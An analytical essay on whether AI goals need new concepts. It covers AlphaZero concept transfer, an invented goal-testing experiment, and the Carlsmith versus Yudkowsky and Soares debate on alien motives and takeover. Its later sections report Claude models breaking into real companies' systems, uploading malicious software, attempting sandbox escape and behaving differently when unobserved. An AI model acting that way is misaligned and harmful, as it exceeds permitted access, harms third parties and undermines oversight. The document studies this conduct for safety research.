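Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to use an AI system as the teacher. They extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reported that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network. Schut and colleagues therefore had to separate the concepts that might be new to people from those that weren't.

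They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue, so they compared the continuation it preferred with others that it rated lower. They then looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred continuation, z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a worse one, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The weights pick out a quantity that is at least as high at each step of the preferred continuation as at the same step of the worse one. For continuations that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Nobody has to know in advance what this quantity is. The researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about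 the best move, because these were more likely to involve something the program learned late in training.

They next checked whether a weaker player, an earlier version of AlphaZero, could learn each concept. In positions illustrating the concept, this version picked the full version's move less than 20% of the time. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

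To test for novelty, the researchers compared the network's activity during AlphaZero's own games with its activity during games between grandmasters. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from the grandmasters', which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests. The novelty test measures how people play rather than what they understand. A grandmaster may know an idea but avoid it because it takes too much calculation during a game.

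The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve, unaided, four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged to which concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

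| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moved the bishop farther forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas without the pawn's advance White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, but solved two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's play.

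Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. AlphaZero's way of combining such ideas surprised the grandmaster, who called it useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what the puzzles for this concept had in common. The evidence that the concepts in this study are alien is fairly weak, although Hewitt and colleagues call them "alien, but learnable". Once the players had seen a plan, they could explain it move by move in ordinary chess terms, but there was no short general description that covered all the plans.

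The evidence that people can learn the concepts is better, but still limited. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error (a measure of how much an average could vary by chance) of 0.12, but their counts imply at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a gain.

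However, the players may have learned only to look for strange moves, after seeing a dozen or more strange solutions, rather than the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think top players are less prone to it because they routinely look for surprising ideas. The researchers addressed the same problem with the weaker version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions, but they describe no such comparison for the grandmasters. The study also doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, since it used only concepts that a weaker network had already learned from examples.

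Chess programs may contain many more unfamiliar concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. This decline does not necessarily mean that unfamiliar concepts replace familiar ones, because the deeper layers might mostly turn an assessment of the position into a choice of move.

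### New strategies and unknown goals

The grandmasters learned new ways to reach a goal they already knew. Schut and colleagues assume that all of AlphaZero's plans have the same final goal, to win or at least draw, and that the concepts they extracted correspond to intermediate aims. Knowing the final goal helped the players learn. When AlphaZero made a puzzling move, they could follow the continuation and see how White ended up with a better position.

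People who don't know a system's goal don't have this help. Suppose we watched antichess, in which a player wins by losing all their pieces, and thought it was ordinary chess. Most of the moves would look like blunders. We would make no progress by asking how each move helped the player checkmate the opponent, because the player wasn't trying to do that.

Some of the method could still work when the goal is unknown. The grandmasters' scores measured how well they predicted AlphaZero's choices, and researchers can measure that for any system. Extracting the concepts would be harder. Schut and colleagues relied on AlphaZero's ratings of different continuations, which they knew were estimates of how the game would turn out. Another system's internal ratings might not match its behavior, as happened with the CoinRun agent at the permeable wall.

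An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), connected AI to research on how children's concepts change. It argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. Young children think that a tall, thin glass contains more juice than a short, wide one, even if they have just watched someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and a child could therefore disagree about how to divide juice fairly. Rane and colleagues mainly want AI systems to learn human concepts, and suggest that words could serve as placeholders in that learning, as in Carey's account.

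Their example also shows that an observer who doesn't know someone's concepts can mistake that person's goal. If a child pours juice to the same height in a wide glass and a narrow one, and keeps the wide one, an adult may think the child is being greedy, when the child may be trying to share equally but judging the amount by height. The adult doesn't need a new word to describe what the child is doing here, because "height" is enough.

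## Testing whether a goal needs a new concept

The adult who suspects the child of greed can check by offering two glasses of the same width. If the child pours equal amounts, "greedy" was probably the wrong description. Researchers can similarly check descriptions of an AI system's goal by testing how well each one helps people predict the system's choices. The results can also suggest whether the researchers lack a word, lack a concept, are using categories that conflict with the system's, or are looking for a goal that isn't there.

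### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, an agent chooses between two objects in each of 400 new situations. Before it chooses, groups of judges predict what it will pick. One group works from the description "wants ripe fruit" and another from "wants red things". A panel of people who have studied the agent writes the best sentence it can about what the agent wants, and a third group works from that sentence.

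The researchers have also noticed a pattern in the agent's internal activity that appears before it picks an object. They call an object T if it sets off this pattern. They show another group of judges many objects that are T and many that aren't, until the judges can sort new ones. Finally, a judge trained this way explains T in ordinary words, at any length, and untrained judges use the explanation to make predictions. The last two rows of the table show two possible results.

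| Judges work from | Correct out of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Wants ripe fruit" | 284 | 71% |
| "Wants red things" | 272 | 68% |
| The panel's best sentence | 316 | 79% |
| T, learned from examples | 376 | 94% |
| A paraphrase of T, if only a word was missing | 372 | 93% |
| A paraphrase of T, if people have to learn T from cases | 320 | 80% |

Guessing would get about 200 right, so even "wants red things" does better than chance. But T does much better than any description people came up with before they learned it.

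If the paraphrase gets 372, it does as well as T for practical purposes, since chance could easily produce a difference of four choices. In that case, English could already express the goal, and T is just a convenient abbreviation, even though the panel missed the goal while writing in English. Similarly, existing language could have expressed entropy before Clausius, but people had missed it.

If the paraphrase gets only 320, it makes up just 4 of the 60 choices by which T beat the panel's sentence. People would then have to learn T from cases. This conclusion would be provisional, because the writer may have explained T badly. Several people should try to paraphrase T before anyone decides that it can't be put into words.

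The judges might also have learned something other than T from the examples. Like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero, they may have learned only general facts about the system. To check this, another group should study the same objects with the labels shuffled. If that group also gets 376, the labels didn't help.

It is harder to show that the agent's categories conflict with ours. When two descriptions disagree about a two-way choice, exactly one is right, so T and "wants ripe fruit" must disagree at least 376 − 284 = 92 times. Anyone who adopts T therefore has to stop predicting from "wants ripe fruit", but that would also be true if "wants ripe fruit" were just a bad guess. The evidence for conflicting categories would be better if judges could learn T only together with two or three related terms, as Kuhn's physics students learned "force" and "mass".

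### Two goals under one name, or none

A term can predict choices well and still cover two mechanisms. Suppose half of the 400 choices were between foods and half between tools, and T predicted 188 of each 200. The researchers then suppress one internal state and run the choices again. If T still predicts 188 of the food choices but only 104 of the tool choices, it has been covering two mechanisms, much as "gene" covered several units until Benzer's experiments separated them. Researchers could keep using T loosely, but they would need two terms to predict what happens when only one mechanism changes.

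T might also predict choices without being a goal. The researchers can test this by blocking the agent's usual route. If they put a fence in front of a T object and the agent walks around it, that is evidence that the agent is trying to reach the object. If the agent keeps pushing against the fence, T may only describe what triggers its movement.

A different problem arises if nobody can beat the panel's 79%. Perhaps there is a pattern that people haven't learned, or perhaps the agent is just erratic. Repeating the choices helps to distinguish these. If the agent picks its favorite 80% of the time and otherwise picks the other object, two runs of the same choice will match with probability

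0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

If repeated choices match only 68% of the time, the panel's sentence may already be about as good as any description can be, leaving little for a new concept to explain. If they nearly always match, the agent is following a rule the panel missed. That rule could still be a list of habits rather than a goal, especially if the agent's preferences form cycles.

### Why the situations must be new

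The judges have to commit to their predictions before the agent chooses. Otherwise the researchers could look at the 24 choices that T got wrong and decide that those objects had been misclassified. T would then fit all 400 choices but explain nothing, because the researchers could have reclassified objects to fit whatever the agent chose. Some German chemists protected phlogiston in this way by blaming contrary results on damp calx. Researchers may revise T after a failure, but they then need a new set of choices to test the revision.

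To identify an agent's goal, researchers need to test the agent in situations where features that usually occur together are separated. Ripe fruit in ordinary orchards tends to be red, soft and sweet, so researchers can't learn which of these the agent cares about by visiting more orchards. They have to intervene, for instance by painting ripe fruit green, just as Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin. Plug-in evaluation of a coined token needs the same precaution.

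### How Anthropic described its models' motives

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It changed details of real situations to find out which description of a motive fit best, though it didn't run a test like the one above. Several Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access.

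In each exercise, the models had to find a hidden piece of information called a flag, and Anthropic found no evidence that they had any goal beyond this assigned task. Anthropic still had to explain why they carried on despite signs that their targets were real. In July, it said that they appeared to believe the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew this explanation, saying that it shouldn't have relied solely on what Claude said it believed. It now blamed "biased reasoning" (interpreting evidence selectively to justify one's actions) and "recklessness" (a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm). *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on August 31, had used the phrase "motivated reasoning" instead.

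To test such descriptions, the researchers edited the record of an incident and let the model continue from there. In the incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. The model interacted with the company's system in 69% of reruns, and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. The rate fell to 23% when they added a notice that access wasn't permitted, and to zero when an operator's note prohibited it. So the model was acting as if it had permission, without having checked, and wasn't continuing because it thought the company was fake.

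Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public site. If it did this only because it thought the site was simulated, evidence that the site was real should have stopped it. Such evidence, given shortly before it committed to the plan, raised the share of reruns in which it said the site might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. Only a direct statement that the site was on the real internet kept it from uploading that way, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

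"Biased" also fits what the model wrote during the incident. When other copies of Mythos 5 looked at the results of the original's actions one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. The original had clearly said so about 1% of the time. A juror who treated evidence this way would be biased in the ordinary sense.

The closest thing to a new term in the assessment is "momentum effect". When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the named systems were part of the exercise, it stopped at once in 90% of runs. When it had already taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic suspects the model's continued activity overrides the instruction. We can explain the term in a sentence, so at most we lacked a word for the effect. But the term is a placeholder, because nobody knows whether the model is neglecting the reminder or giving it less weight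 than its own recent actions.

"Recklessness" may refer to more than one trait. In simulated hacking exercises, Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 27%. In coding tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a restricted environment, Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape and Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs. If recklessness were a single trait, the models should have ranked more consistently across the two tests. But Anthropic warns that such results depend on how its automated tester works, so the difference may not reflect two traits.

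Ordinary words were therefore enough to describe the goal, and they described the motives well enough to suggest useful experiments. The word "believe" caused the most trouble. Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers about whether its targets were real, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about questions such as what it means for a model to hold a belief. Motivated reasoning in people normally means that a wish distorts a belief, but the phrase's meaning is less clear for a model whose stated belief depends on how someone asks. If this case calls for a new concept, that concept would probably replace "belief" rather than describe an unfamiliar goal.

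### Where the analogy with science weakens

A model's motives may change in its next round of training, whereas oxygen stayed the same while chemists argued about it. Anthropic scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The average for Claude Opus 5 fell from about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning to 1.9 midway through. A term people learned from the earlier version might no longer fit the later one. Researchers can keep a frozen copy to study, but the public will often be using a newer model.

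Training also allows experiments that Lavoisier could not do, because he couldn't change oxygen's properties. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5, whose average score was about 5.2, and trained it further with more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits. Its average fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. If such training reduced all the behaviors under a term by about the same amount, that would be some evidence that the term named one thing.

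Unlike red mercury calx, which gives off the same gas whether or not anyone is observing it, a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when the question said that the people running the exercise wouldn't see the answer. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being evaluated. Psychologists have a similar problem with human subjects, so the contrast is with chemistry and physics, not with all of science. If the invented agent recognized all 400 situations as tests, T might describe only how it behaves during tests.

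Researchers can inspect and alter a network's internal states. They can also return it to the same moment many times and change one line, which no psychologist can do with a person. One inspection method that Anthropic used translates a model's internal activity into English. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation indicated that they were real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the method can make things up. The method is even less suited to finding a concept that English lacks, because its output is always in English. For that, researchers would do better to alter an internal state and see which choices change, as Pierucci and colleagues suggest.

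### How much the name matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his coauthor Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs will have strange motives and that the result will be catastrophic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, breaks their argument into three premises:

- Current training methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward.
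- What such an AI wants most is a world that people would consider basically worthless.
- A superintelligent AI will be able to take over the world and get what it wants most.

On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used the human diet to explain the role of training. Our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty food led them to eat healthily, because the sweet and fatty foods they could find were good for them. Once people could make Oreos, the same taste led them to eat badly. A small gap between what people wanted and what was good for them became a large one when their options changed.

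Yudkowsky and Soares think current chatbots already show such gaps. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of their book's online supplement, discusses cases in which ChatGPT fed users' delusions, even though it will say that doing so is harmful. They suggest that ChatGPT may be pursuing a particular kind of user satisfaction or an upbeat rhythm in users' replies, but they think it is more likely pursuing a mix of things "too peculiar and complicated for any of us to guess at today". Such a goal would be missing from everyone's list, though people might still be able to describe it at length.

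But the argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can name the drives. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips would be just as dangerous. On this view, an AI with partly familiar drives wouldn't be much safer either. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes an AI that wants to preserve humanity, but only after editing people to suit its other preferences.

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his reply, has some doubts about the first premise. Language models learn human concepts such as honesty early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. He also hadn't seen any especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal. But he finds it plausible that AIs will have strange motives, and his main objection is that strange motives wouldn't be enough to cause disaster.

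The argument is strongest for an AI that pushes the whole future toward whatever it values most, since even a small error in its values could be ruinous. Carlsmith thinks developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions safely, which includes refusing to seize power or resist shutdown. Such an AI doesn't need exactly human motives as long as it behaves safely in the dangerous situations it actually encounters. Similarly, image classifiers apparently don't recognize cats the way we do, since they make mistakes that no person would, but they can still be reliable enough with new pictures of cats.

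Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty. The two concepts led to the same behavior in training but differ in some other cases. If they also agree whenever a lie would help the AI gain power, schmonesty will protect people as well as honesty would. Carlsmith suspects that small differences between concepts matter less when a motive rules out certain actions, as this one does, than when the AI is trying to maximize a goal. A classifier with a slightly odd concept of cats can still recognize an ordinary cat, but using that concept to design the most catlike image possible could go badly wrong.

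Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the two concepts will diverge in exactly the dangerous cases. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* argues that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, because it would have so many new options. Carlsmith replies that developers may be able to avoid such a sudden change. They could make an AI more capable while it has no opportunity to go rogue, test it extensively at that level, and only then give it more freedom. This would make its new situations more familiar, but it wouldn't help if the AI was deliberately behaving well during the tests, which Carlsmith also worries about.

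Carlsmith is right that strange motives don't by themselves imply disaster. Familiar motives don't guarantee safety either, since the models in the Anthropic incidents did real harm while trying to finish an assigned task. But his reply only gives a reason to think that alien motives could be safe, and doesn't provide a way to tell whether they are. He acknowledges that such motives make an AI's behavior harder to predict, and calls the prospect of relying on them in very powerful systems "extremely scary".

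For safety, which choices a description gets wrong matters more than how many it predicts. "Wants ripe fruit" would be an adequate description of the invented agent if all 116 of its errors were about which fruit the agent preferred, but T would be inadequate if even one of its 24 errors involved the agent hurting someone to get what it wanted. To find such cases, Carlsmith recommends red-teaming, in which testers look for situations that make a system misbehave. He suggests keeping some of these tests out of training, since an AI trained on all of them might pass without becoming any safer elsewhere. A word for schmonesty would be valuable if it helped testers decide where to look.
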